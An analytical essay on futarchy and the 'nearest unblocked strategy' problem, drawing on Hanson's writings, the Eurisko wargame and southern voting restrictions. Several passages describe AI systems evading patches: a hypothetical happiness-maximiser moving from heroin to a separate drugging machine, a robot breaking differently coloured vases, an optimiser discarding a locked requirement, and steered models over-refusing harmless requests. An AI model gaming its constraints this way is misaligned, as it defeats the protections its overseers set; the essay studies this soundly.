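# Policy proposals that obey a list of prohibitions but defeat its purpose while raising a metric

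## Governing by a metric with a list of prohibited policies

Many institutions guide their decisions by an official number, or metric. Companies watch their share price, and governments watch gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. Under a more radical design, the institution adopts whatever policy forecasters expect to raise the metric. No metric covers everything people care about, so such a design usually includes a fixed, written list of policies that the institution may not adopt however much they would raise the metric, called the prohibited list. Each item is meant to protect some interest, such as equal access to the vote or security in one's home.

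A policy can stay off the list, raise the metric, and still do the harm that people wrote the list to prevent. This is easiest to see in a system that spells out both the metric and the limits. The best known is futarchy, a form of government that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would decide which policies would raise it. No country governs itself this way, but a few online organisations that issue tokens do. CoinDesk (2025) reported that one of them, MetaDAO, was hiring Hanson because traders had priced its token higher if it hired him.

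### Two prices for one decision

Futarchy uses decision markets to estimate the metric twice, once assuming that a proposal passes and once assuming that it fails. Suppose a country scores its welfare from 0 to 1, and someone proposes opening a valley to mining. An exchange sets up two markets for contracts that pay one dollar times the welfare score. Contracts in the first market pay only if the valley opens, and those in the second pay only if it stays closed. The exchange cancels every trade in the market whose condition fails and returns the money.

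Suppose the first contract trades at 62 cents and the second at 60. If the valley opens, a buyer in the first market gains 3 cents if the score is 0.65 and loses 7 cents if it is 0.55. If the valley never opens, the buyer gets the 62 cents back. The buyer therefore needs to consider only the cases in which the mine goes ahead, and will pay up to the average score expected across them. In Hanson's notation, the first price is an estimate of E[W|N], expected welfare W given the new policy N, and the second is an estimate of E[W|Q], expected welfare given the status quo Q. The difference of 0.02 is how much traders think the mine would add to the score.

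A market can produce the same estimate without cancelling trades if people trade an asset that pays $W if N happens for some fraction of an asset that pays $1 if N happens. The first asset is worth p(N) × E[W|N] and the second is worth p(N), so the fraction at which they trade is E[W|N].

Hanson trusts such prices because ordinary betting markets have forecast well. They came closer than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales 6 times out of 8. These are short-range questions, and national welfare over decades is much harder to forecast. But the problem of evasion arises even if the markets forecast the metric perfectly.

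### The basic rule

Hanson's short manifesto, *Futarchy*, gives the rule in one line: when a betting market clearly estimates that a policy would increase expected national welfare, the policy becomes law. The full version in the longer paper has more parts. A proposal becomes law at once if:

- the proposal is valid;
- a valid market clearly estimates that national welfare, as defined today, would be higher with the proposal than without it;
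- no valid market clearly estimates that the proposal would lower national welfare as defined after a set delay, for example a year.

The new law then overrides any conflicting law except the constitution. Hanson suggests that "clearly" could mean a price gap of at least twice the bid-ask spread (the difference between the best buy and sell offers) in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. With half-cent spreads, the mine's 2-cent lead would be enough.

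The last condition is a veto meant to catch mistakes in the metric. Representatives may have left something out of the definition of welfare, and a harmful policy may be hard to undo by the time they fix the definition. Anyone who notices the omission early can bet that representatives will fix it within the year. If other traders agree, the veto market shows a loss and the proposal fails.

This gives some protection to interests that the metric neglects, but only where traders expect representatives to change the metric. If most representatives don't mind the harm, traders have no change to bet on. The veto also doesn't respond to a patch, meaning a prohibition added to the list after a harmful policy has come to light, because a patch changes what the government may do next year but not the definition of welfare.

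The rules for what counts as a valid policy provide most of the protection for rights. Some are procedural. A proposal must name a short period in which it can pass, what people must do to comply, and which earlier policies it replaces. Others restrict what a policy can do. It may not violate constitutional guarantees such as a bill of rights, and it may not "substantially and systematically" influence how officials define or measure welfare. Without this last rule, traders would approve a policy that raised the welfare score by changing how officials calculate it.

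Hanson would have courts decide whether a policy is valid. He would also let them strike down a change to the welfare definition that is too directly an attempt to enact a particular policy, such as a term that jumps if a certain road is built. To apply that test, judges must consider the purpose of the change, not just its form. For ordinary proposals, the rule requires only that they not violate the guarantees, and it does not specify how generously a court should read those guarantees.

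### Two ways of protecting a right

Hanson suggests two ways to protect basic rights, which a country could use together. The first is to include rights violations in the metric. The government collects statistics on violations, and the definition of welfare gives them a large negative weight. The second is to let courts reject policies that violate certain stated rights.

A negative weight reduces the welfare score in proportion to the harm a policy does. Suppose the score falls by 0.001 for every thousand people whom the state evicts from their homes, and the mine, worth 0.02, requires 5,000 evictions. The penalty is 0.005, the net gain is 0.015, and the policy passes. With a penalty ten times as large it would fail. The weight therefore protects people only until the gain exceeds the penalty, after which the government may override their rights without asking them. Its advantage is that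 it covers every way of causing the harm, including ways nobody thought of, provided the statistics record the harm. If officials count only formal eviction orders, they miss a family that leaves because the state cut off its water.

Judicial rejection has the opposite strengths. If a court finds that an eviction law violates a stated right, it blocks the law no matter how much the mine is worth. But the court can block only what its judges read the text as forbidding. A judge could object to the water policy under a broad guarantee of security in one's home, but would have very little room to do so under a closed list of banned measures that includes "eviction without consent".

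Either way, the limits will be under steady pressure. In a later blog post, *Futarchy And Self-Dealing Governance*, Hanson wrote that constitutional limits are probably the part of the system that futarchy "would most consistently try to undermine". Except when a government gains by binding itself, a limit can only make the metric harder to raise. A prohibition makes a difference only when it blocks a policy that traders would have approved, so it leaves a gain in the metric for anyone who can find a similar policy that the prohibition allows.

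The first of two related warnings in Hanson's original paper concerns measurement error. Speculators will favour whatever raises measured welfare, and a policy can do that by improving people's lives or by widening the gap between measured and actual welfare. He replies that businesses cope with imperfect measures of performance, and that any government that learns from crude statistics runs the same risk. That seems right, but legislators who read GDP figures today can still refuse a policy they find shameful. Under the basic rule, they could do so only by redefining welfare.

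The second warning is that an unclear proposal may be honest but careless, or it may be an "insincere attempt to slip in policies" that traders would reject if they were plainly worded. Hanson's answer is that traders will average over the likely interpretations. This protects only the metric, because a trader who suspects that a vague clause will empty the valley marks the price down only if emptying the valley lowers measured welfare. The trader also earns nothing by getting the proposal rejected, since rejection cancels the bets. And because a proposal may specify who interprets it, the person who drafts a vague clause can also choose who decides what it means.

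### What a proposer stands to gain

Somebody has to write the proposals, and Hanson wants to reward people for good ones without drowning traders in bad ones. In his illustrative scheme anyone may propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, and receives ten times the fee if the policy passes. With a probability p of approval, the expected profit is

p × $1,000,000 − $100,000,

which is positive whenever p is above 10%. Research and drafting push the threshold up: at $50,000 a proposal it becomes 15%. A private stake pushes it down. A mining company that would make $9 million from the valley collects $10 million in all if its proposal passes, so a 1% chance is enough to break even. Such stakes are common. Hanson, in *Futarchy and the Transfer Problem*, observes that people justify policies by the size of the pie but often care more about their own share of it.

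These odds make it worthwhile to try many versions of an idea. A firm that submits twenty drafts, each with a 20% chance, pays $2 million in fees and expects four approvals worth $4 million. Its expected profit is the same whether or not the drafts harm a protected interest. The proposer loses money only when traders doubt the gain in the metric or a court finds a violation.

Few private citizens could pay the $100,000 fee, which also applies to repeals. Villagers who wanted to repeal the mining policy would have to find the money and then convince traders that repeal would raise the metric. If the mine did raise the metric, their attempt to repeal the policy would fail.

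Hanson has since changed the scheme. In *Futarchy Details*, he prefers to auction a limited number of proposal slots, perhaps one a day or one a week, and to pay successful proposers a fraction of the estimated value of their policies, "maybe a third". Having fewer proposals should help by giving traders more time to study each one. But the reward now grows with the gain in the metric, so proposers have an incentive to seek the largest gain available, and some of the largest gains may come from policies close to those the list forbids.

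In the same post, Hanson describes what he calls the hardest problem he knows of. An organisation might have $100 invested in it and use the capital invested over the next twenty years as its metric. Someone then offers to invest $1 more in exchange for 60% of the ownership. If the deal left other investment unchanged, the metric would rise and traders should approve it, although the existing owners would lose most of what they had. Hanson considers ruling out "certain defined redistribution proposals" in advance, through a deeper layer of rules that is harder to change. This is another list of prohibitions, with the usual weakness that a proposal can obey the list and still defeat its purpose. For example, a rule against transferring shares to a proposer would not obviously stop a contract that overpaid the same person for advice.

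### Evasive proposals

An evasive proposal avoids every policy on the prohibited list and raises the metric, but harms a protected interest much as a listed policy would. Suppose the list bars evicting residents without their consent, and the mine needs an empty valley. An evasive proposal could end road maintenance, water supply and schooling in all settlements of fewer than 300 people above a certain altitude, without mentioning eviction. The state saves money, most households leave within two years, and the mine opens.

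The proposal gets through because the list doesn't mention the withdrawal of services, and the metric either ignores the loss of a home or counts it for less than the ore is worth. Closing either gap would stop it. A policy can meet the definition without bad intent, since a proposer who tried drafts until one scored well could arrive at this one without thinking about the people in the valley. Applying the definition takes judgement, because "in much the way" is a matter of degree. For example, few people would call a rise in bus fares eviction by other means, even though it also makes some people move.

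If the bill instead ordered the residents out, it would plainly violate the list. A court could reject it by comparing it with the list, without needing to ask what the list was for.

An evasive proposal really would raise the metric, so it differs from a forecasting error, in which traders misjudge the metric or the price misstates what they believe. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails, and traders will learn which before the market closes. The organisers then flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. Coin A is the better bet at the start, yet in a real trial traders priced B far above it, because bets on B count only if B turns out to be the heads coin. Otherwise the organisers flip A and return the money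 bet on B. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* describes the general problem as a difference between the outcome given a decision and the outcome that the decision would cause. Its remedy is to fix the time of the decision so that no news arrives between the price and the choice. Better forecasting of this kind does not stop an evasive proposal and, if anything, makes its approval more dependable.

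Tampering with the measurement raises the metric without producing the gain it is supposed to record. Betting markets already give people reasons to do this. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, lists "manipulated temperature readings" among the recent scandals around the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) connects such incentives with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Hanson's validity condition excludes policies that substantially distort the measurement, and he would have several agencies collect the same data and use the median figure. This may well catch a false reading, but it would not stop the valley proposal, because the ore is real and every agency would count it.

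## Why banning one policy favours a similar one

Banning a policy does not remove the reason it scored well, just as banning eviction did not remove the mine's need for an empty valley. Writers on AI safety call the likely result the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the permitted option most similar to the banned one. The fullest account is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that partly covers how to make AI systems do what people want.

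Its main example is an imaginary AI system that maximises human happiness. As the system becomes more capable, it can consider more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers penalise this, and the system's best plan becomes giving people cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedules, and the best plan becomes research into an unscheduled drug. After they penalise all forcible drugging by the system, the best plan becomes building a separate machine to do the drugging, then paying people to do it, then advertising drugs for voluntary use. Each patch works until the system can consider more options.

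Arbital expects this pattern only under three conditions:

- The search picks options for their consequences, so whatever favoured the blocked option also favours others that lead to the same result.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to describe every neighbour of the blocked option.
- Nobody has a complete statement of what is valued, so nobody can simply tell the search to avoid everything bad.

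Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. If a rule forbids playing in the centre, anyone can check all eight other squares. The centre lies on four winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two, so no permitted square is an equal substitute and the ban works. Chess is far too large to check in this way, but it fails the third condition. Checkmate has an exact definition, so programmers can reward winning directly and don't need to forbid bad moves one at a time.

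Futarchy meets all three conditions. Traders judge a proposal by its effect on the metric, drafters can word a policy in endless ways, and the list of prohibitions exists only because the metric leaves things out.

Hanson's basic rule, combined with a list of prohibited policies, is very close to a design that maximises something and then rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. A commenter on the Arbital page objected that nobody sensible would build a system that way, because it "looks totally doomed". The commenter may be right about AI systems, but here the objection counts against the design and doesn't undermine the argument that banning one policy favours a similar one.

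### When a similar policy exists and when it wins

The argument can be put formally. Let m(x) be the amount by which policy x raises the metric, h(x) the harm it does to protected interests, and B the set of banned policies. An institution that wants the highest metric it can legally get will

maximise m(x) over all x not in B.

Suppose the best policy of all, b, is in B, and the nearest permitted policy, n, is a distance d away from it. Suppose also that m changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and h by at most K. Then

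m(n) ≥ m(b) − Ld and h(n) ≥ h(b) − Kd.

If the ban is narrow, d is small, and n scores almost as well as b and does almost as much harm.

This shows that such a policy exists, but the institution may not choose it, because the highest-scoring permitted policy may be quite different and harmless. The chosen policy must still score at least m(b) − Ld. If every harmless policy scores less than that, the institution will choose a harmful one, though not necessarily n.

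The assumption of smoothness can also fail. Life imprisonment is the obvious neighbour of the death penalty, but it does much less harm to someone wrongly convicted, because the state can still release them. A ban works well when the harm drops sharply at its edge, as it does here. It also works when the metric drops sharply there, because no policy just outside the ban is then worth proposing. Widening a ban increases d and so weakens both guarantees, but it usually blocks more harmless policies too.

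### A duty to work

Consider an invented example. A country's metric rewards employment, and its prohibited list bans a legal duty to work. Four policies would raise the metric:

| Policy | Metric | Harm | Metric minus 0.019 × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duty to work | +3.0 | 80 | 1.48 |
| End all benefits, housing and health care for people without work | +2.8 | 72 | 1.43 |
| The same, but keep health care | +2.7 | 68 | 1.41 |
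| Wage subsidy | +1.5 | 0 | 1.50 |

Once the duty to work is banned, the top-ranked permitted policy is to end all support. People may then lawfully refuse to work, but those who refuse will have no income, home or doctor. If legislators also ban ending all three kinds of support together, the version that keeps health care ranks first. Two bans have reduced the harm only from 80 to 68. A third ban puts the subsidy first, but only because the table lists just four policies. A real drafter could propose another version that keeps housing instead of health care, or one that exempts people over 60.

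In the last column, the country drops the bans and instead subtracts 0.019 metric points for each unit of harm. The subsidy comes first at once, as it would with any weight above 1.5/80, or 0.01875.

Like any negative weight in the metric, the penalty works only if officials can measure the harm, and at a weight of 0.019 they must measure it accurately. If they recorded the harm of the duty to work as 78 instead of 80, its score would rise to 1.52 and it would beat the subsidy. A heavier weight would leave more room for error. A ban on the duty to work needs no estimate of harm, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on how AI systems exploit flawed scores, notes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty. Officials can also use both. At a weight of 0.0185, the penalty alone would select the duty to work and the ban alone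 would select the end of all support, but together they select the subsidy.

So far the example assumes that the country picks only the best policy. Futarchy instead adopts any policy that traders clearly expect to beat the status quo, and at a weight of 0.019 every policy in the table meets that test. Suppose the country has already adopted the subsidy and someone proposes ending all support for people without work. If the effects of the two policies add up, the proposal still gains 1.43 after the penalty, so it passes. Stopping all three harmful policies would require a weight of about 0.04, roughly twice the weight needed to rank the subsidy first.

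Under futarchy, a harmful policy similar to the banned one can pass without being the best permitted policy. The fact that such a policy can exist without being chosen is therefore much less reassuring for futarchy than for a system that picks one winner.

### Eurisko and the wargame

One real set of patches dates from 1982 and involved a computer program called Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Each entrant spent a trillion imaginary credits on warships, under rules that ran to more than a hundred pages. Eurisko began with a conventional fleet, varied it, simulated battles between the variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program ran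 some 10,000 battles.

Most entrants in 1981 brought fleets of about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem and thought a fleet of that kind was optimal. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small weapons, and it won. Lenat readily admits in *EURISKO* that the program's discoveries were mostly loopholes in the rules and had little to do with naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

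The organisers then changed the rules. They outlawed a fighter that flew itself to the battle and threw away the extra equipment on arrival. They also prohibited repairs. Until then, a losing fleet could leave a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit in front, withdraw the others to mend them, and start the battle again. Without repairs, the tiny ship lost most of its value. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of the changes, proposed further patches, including a limit on missiles, which had weighed nothing and never run out. Housman also wanted a clearer rule against robots, because many human players were using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots.

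According to Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Eurisko's 1982 fleet consisted mainly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, too late for the program to start from nothing. But some general lessons from 1981 still applied, such as a preference for nearly extreme designs. The organisers said they would discontinue the tournament if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he did not enter.

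This is good evidence that a search can still succeed after a round of patches, but weaker evidence that it moves to the *nearest* unblocked option, since fast ships without armour are very different from slow ships with a lot of it. The program also had Lenat's help. He reviewed its results about every twelve hours of running time, removed design rules he considered bad, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win. People proposing policies could divide the work with a program in much the same way, and language models can already search real regulations for loopholes, as they do in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026).

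*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) shows in a more controlled experiment that a prohibition can become less effective while its wording stays the same. The researchers used a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions to make it more accurate at judging the sentiment of short texts. They added seven fixed requirements to the instructions. One, which reduced accuracy on 26% of the examples, required the model to escalate any text that mentioned "film" or "movie". When the program could edit the requirements, it sacrificed this one and left the other kinds alone, even in a version that told it not to edit them. When the researchers locked the text, the requirement survived word for word, but the model's compliance with it fell from 96.5% before the optimisation to 66.8% afterwards. Changes to the surrounding instructions had weakened it, though the researchers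 don't yet know which ones. The valley proposal gets around the ban on eviction in much the same way.

### Inferring the restriction from its patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI could learn general restrictions from patches, the specific prohibitions added to correct its behaviour. He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the owner adds a new patch each time. Armstrong would have the robot infer from these patches that it should not break any vases. He hoped that a system might generalise much further, inferring from patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether any set of patches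 could teach that much, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

The work example shows one difficulty. The three bans fit at least three general restrictions:

- Do not make anyone's subsistence depend on working. This would stop the next few variants and allow the subsidy.
- Do not impose a duty to work or withdraw public support from people without work. This would miss a law that let private landlords evict tenants who lost their jobs.
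- Do not use the law to get people into work. This would block the subsidy as well.

More bans of the same kind may not settle which reading is correct, because they only give examples of what is forbidden. Legislators would also need to give examples of what is allowed. Stating that a wage subsidy is acceptable would rule out the third reading, but not the second.

One commenter on Armstrong's post was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the restriction people want is also the simplest one that fits. Here the simplest restriction might be to leave work and benefits alone, which would protect people from the harmful policies but also rule out most ways of helping them.

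A third commenter pointed out that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break the others. People generalise well from a rule when they share its purpose. But a proposer may understand the purpose perfectly and still gain more by reading the rule narrowly, so someone else would have to infer what the rule is meant to prohibit.

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much a broader reading of a prohibition might block unnecessarily. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of altering a model's internal activity so that it refuses harmful requests it used to answer. The tests included reworded and translated versions of each request, along with harmless requests that used similar words or had a similar structure. On one small model, Gemma 4B, a blunt method raised the refusal rate for harmful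 requests from 18% to 87%, but the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse fell from 99% to 28%. With a more selective method, the model refused 88% of the harmful requests and let through 87% of the harmless ones. So a ban can extend to similar policies without blocking everything around them, though even the more selective method made the model refuse more harmless requests. The test was also easier than the one a list of prohibitions would face, because nobody was searching for harmful requests that the altered model would still answer.

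### Listing what is permitted

Arbital instead favours listing the kinds of action that are allowed and excluding everything else. In the work example, the list might include wage subsidies, job training and public nurseries. Ending all support for people without work would then be ruled out without anyone having to foresee it.

The main advantage of a list of permitted policies over a list of prohibited ones is that omissions usually do less harm. A harmful policy missing from the prohibited list gets through, while a useful policy missing from the permitted list is held up until someone adds it. That delay could still do serious harm in an epidemic or a banking crisis.

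A list of permitted policies would be a serious limitation for futarchy even in ordinary times, because much of futarchy's appeal is that anyone can propose a policy that officials never thought of. A short list of familiar measures would leave proposers little to discover, while a list of broad categories would leave them more but would again allow policies that obey the rules and defeat their purpose. For example, "changes to benefit rates" sounds harmless, but it includes setting the rate to zero.

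Limits within each category would help. If the entry allowed benefit rates to rise but not fall, officials could check that no policy under it cut anyone's payments. This would bring the permitted policies closer to a set small enough for a person to check in full. Officials would still have to check the eligibility rules, because a government could raise the rate and make almost everyone ineligible.

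## Voting restrictions after the Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 to 1965

Between 1890 and 1965, southern US states used eligibility rules to keep most of their Black citizens from voting. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870 after the Civil War, forbids the federal government or any state to deny or abridge a citizen's right to vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". Its list of prohibitions has three entries, and its purpose is to protect equal access to the vote. Most of the southern laws mentioned none of the three. When a court struck one down, legislators often replaced it with another that had much the same effect.

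The comparison with futarchy is imperfect because these legislators had no official metric to raise, and many of them simply wanted to exclude Black voters. But the history shows how people can keep evading a prohibition for decades, and how long it can take to close the loopholes.

### What Congress left off the list

Congress knew that the list was short. The law professor Travis Crum, in *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment* (2024), describes five kinds of draft that members considered in early 1869. They would have:

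- forbidden discrimination by race, colour or previous servitude;
- forbidden discrimination on a longer list of grounds, including birthplace, property, education and creed;
- given nearly every adult male citizen the vote;
- given citizens of African descent the same right to vote as other citizens;
- given Congress the power to abolish any state restriction on voting.

Several members of Congress predicted that the shortest list of prohibitions would still let states keep Black men from voting. Samuel Shellabarger, a representative from Ohio, argued that if the amendment named only three forbidden grounds, states could use any other, and he cited Massachusetts's literacy test as one the South could copy. Senator Oliver Morton thought that Louisiana and Georgia could exclude 49 of every 50 Black men by testing education or intelligence.

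Both chambers passed a longer list by the necessary two-thirds, but never at the same time. The Senate approved one in early February by 39 votes to 16, but the House rejected it by 133 to 37. The Senate then went back to the three grounds, adding only a right to hold office. Three days later the House changed its mind and voted 140 to 37 to add birthplace, property and creed. A conference committee met for three hours and returned only the three grounds, dropping the right to hold office. Morton said, "I will take what I can get," and both chambers accepted the committee's version.

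Members had practical reasons to keep the list short. Massachusetts wanted to keep its literacy test, Rhode Island had a property requirement that kept most Irish immigrants from voting, and western Republicans feared that Chinese immigrants might one day become citizens. When George Boutwell, who had introduced the House draft, tried to add education and property to the list, he lost 95 to 45. He had already warned that a broader amendment might fail in the House or in the states. He may have been right, since even the narrow version was ratified by only 29 of the 37 states, one more than the minimum. Anyone drafting a list of prohibitions is likely to have the same problem, because some of the people who must approve it will be using policies close to those it forbids.

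Under the draft that gave Congress a general power over voting restrictions, lawmakers would not have had to foresee every kind of restriction. The Senate rejected it 38 to 6. Its sponsor, George Williams of Oregon, wanted it partly so that states could keep excluding Chinese men, and it would have protected nobody unless Congress chose to act. The final Amendment has a similar weakness because it leaves enforcement laws to Congress. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), enforcement became patchy as support for racial equality faded, and Congress repealed most of the early enforcement laws in 1894, as the new restrictions were spreading.

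Scholars still disagree about what the three grounds cover. Earl Maltz, a legal historian, holds that they reach only laws that mention race openly, and that Congress knowingly left alone even neutral tests meant to exclude Black voters. Crum argues that they also cover close stand-ins for race, such as ancestry. He cites Senator William Stewart, who managed the draft and told colleagues that it would stop states from excluding people because their class had been enslaved. But the rejected drafts support the narrow reading, because if Congress considered forbidding education tests and decided not to, a court has some reason to think such tests are allowed. Virginia's lawyers still relied on this history in 1965. Their *The Legislative History of the Framing and Adoption of the Fifteenth Amendment* (Button, McIlwaine and Wickham, 1965) gave the Supreme Court an account of the drafting that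 focused on the states' power to require literacy.

### How the devices worked

Mississippi's constitution of 1890 combined most of the devices that other states later copied. A voter had to have lived in the state for two years and in the election district for one, and to have paid a poll tax of $2 a year for the previous two years. He must not have committed certain crimes. From 1892 he also had to read a section of the state constitution, understand it when somebody read it to him, or give a "reasonable" interpretation of it.

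None of these rules mentioned race. The residence rule mattered because many Black families were tenant farmers who changed farms at the end of a season. These families had little cash, so even a small tax could be a serious obstacle, especially when it was due months before the election and the voter had to keep the receipt. Alabama later let unpaid tax build up at $1.50 a year, to a maximum of $36. The disqualifying crimes included theft, arson, bigamy and obtaining goods under false pretences, but not murder or rape. The drafters chose offences they believed Black men were more likely to commit. Mississippi's supreme court acknowledged in 1896 that the convention could not discriminate against the race itself and had therefore discriminated against its characteristics.

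Even a fairly administered literacy test would have excluded most Black applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that in seven southern states in 1890, more than two thirds of Black adults could not read or write, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. Before the Civil War, most slave states had made it a crime to teach Black people to read. The tests would also have excluded many white applicants, so the states added other ways for them to qualify. South Carolina's 1895 convention exempted anyone who could "understand" and "explain" a passage of the state constitution. Senator Ben Tillman, who dominated the convention, told the delegates that there was no fraud in this: "It is just simply showing partiality, perhaps." He said another alternative, a $300 property qualification, would let in some more white men and a few more Black men.

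The grandfather clause aimed voting tests more precisely at Black men by excusing any man who had been able to vote, or whose ancestor had, on some date before Black men could. Louisiana introduced one in its constitution of 1898. The state had about 130,000 registered Black voters at the start of 1897, about 5,300 by 1900, and about 1,300 by 1904. The constitution was not the only cause of this decline. A law of 1896 had already made every voter register again, which removed most Black voters from the rolls before the new tests began.

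Registrars' discretion became more important with time. By the 1960s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the main method of keeping Black people from voting was to apply the tests unequally. Courts had found unequal application in all 26 of the federal government's voting cases from Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi that had reached a final judgment. A Louisiana registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's interpretation of the state constitution. In one Mississippi county, the registrar asked Black applicants to interpret a provision on the interest rate of the "Chickasaw School Fund". In another, the registrar rejected six Black applicants with university degrees, including three with master's degrees.

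Early challenges to these devices failed. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), Williams, a Black man indicted for murder by an all-white grand jury, argued that the state had unlawfully kept Black men off the voter rolls and therefore off juries, since it chose jurors from among voters. The Supreme Court ruled that the laws did not discriminate on their face and that Williams had not shown that officials applied them unfairly.

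In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Jackson Giles challenged the unfair application of Alabama's voter registration rules on behalf of more than 5,000 Black citizens of Montgomery County. Men who registered before 1903 kept the vote for life, while everyone else would face harder tests. Giles asked the court to put him on the rolls. The justices refused, partly because he was claiming a right under the same law he called void. They also thought a court could not supervise Alabama's elections, and a remedy for a political wrong on that scale would have to come from the state or Congress. But Alabama had designed the scheme, and Congress had recently repealed its enforcement laws.

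### Oklahoma, 1910 to 1939

Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and at first let almost all adult male citizens vote. In 1910 it added a literacy test and a grandfather clause, which exempted from the test anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866 and their descendants. Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*, report that only 57 of the 55,684 Black people in Oklahoma in 1900 met that standard. The clause also exempted European immigrants and their descendants, according to BlackPast's *Guinn v. United States (1915)*.

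The Republican administration in Washington declined to act, although Black voters may have held the balance of power in Oklahoma. Local federal attorneys prosecuted two election officers, Frank Guinn and J.J. Beal, anyway for enforcing the clause, and won convictions in 1911. In June 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court held the clause void in *Guinn & Beal v. United States*. It also struck down the literacy test because it could not separate the test from the clause.

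By then Oklahoma had held its 1914 general election under the void rules. The legislature took advantage of this in a special session in February 1916, passing a registration law that automatically kept everyone who had voted in 1914 on the rolls. Anyone else who was already qualified had to register between 30 April and 11 May 1916, or by the end of June if they were ill or away from the county. Those who missed the deadline permanently lost the right to vote.

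The new law had no literacy test or ancestry clause, and it applied to anyone who had not voted in 1914. But most of those who had voted that year were people the grandfather clause had allowed to vote. The law gave people twelve days to register, which was supposed to make up for five years of exclusion.

The law lasted 23 years. I.W. Lane, a Black man who had been qualified to vote in 1916 but had not been registered, tried to register in October 1934, and county officials refused. He sued three of them for $5,000. The trial judge directed a verdict for the officials, and an appeals court upheld it because it found no proof that they had administered the law unfairly. In *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law itself violated the Fifteenth Amendment, which it said "nullifies sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

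Lane won partly because he sought damages from officials, whereas Giles had asked to be put on the rolls. The decision in Giles's case had left open the possibility of a suit for damages. Between 1898 and 1939 the Amendment stayed the same, but judges became more willing to look beyond the wording of a state's law. The three grounds were therefore not quite as weak as their history up to 1915 suggests. But the court did not strike down the 1916 deadline until 1939, so a man who missed it could have been barred from voting for 23 years.

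### Texas, 1923 to 1953

In Texas the dispute was over primary elections, in which a party's supporters choose its candidates. Democrats won almost every office in the state, so anyone who could not vote in the Democratic primary had very little say in who governed.

In 1923, the Texas legislature passed a law barring Black people from Democratic primaries. Lawrence Nixon, a doctor in El Paso, sued, and in *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927) the Supreme Court struck the law down under the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to give people the equal protection of the laws. Within months, Texas replaced it with a law that did not mention race but let each party's executive committee decide who could vote in its primary. The Democrats' committee promptly admitted white Democrats "and none other".

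Nixon sued again. According to Ferrell History's *Nixon v. Herndon*, the justices in *Nixon v. Condon* (1932) treated the new procedure as another state effort of the kind they had already struck down. The committee got its power from a state law, so its decision counted as the state's. Three weeks after the ruling, the party's convention adopted the same restriction without any law authorising it. This evasion worked because the court unanimously decided in *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935) that the party was a private organisation and that its convention could choose who took part.

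The convention's rule lasted until *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), when the court reversed itself. Because Texas law regulated primaries closely and used them to decide who appeared on the ballot, the justices saw the primary as an integral part of the election and the party's discrimination as discrimination by the state.

One version remained in Fort Bend County, near Houston, where an all-white club called the Jaybird Democratic Association held its own vote before the primary. The winners then entered the primary, usually unopposed, and went on to take office. The club received no state money and used no state election machinery. In *Terry v. Adams* (1953) the court ruled against it by eight votes to one. The eight justices recognised the evasion but did not agree on a rule against it. They gave three different sets of reasons, none of which had a majority.

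Texas is a better example of a move to the *nearest* unblocked strategy than Eurisko's warships, which changed a great deal when the rules changed. Over thirty years, the same people were excluded from the election that mattered, and only the body that ordered the exclusion changed, from the legislature to a committee, then to a convention. The Jaybirds fit this sequence less neatly, because they had been holding their votes since 1889, though these became more useful once the other arrangements were gone.

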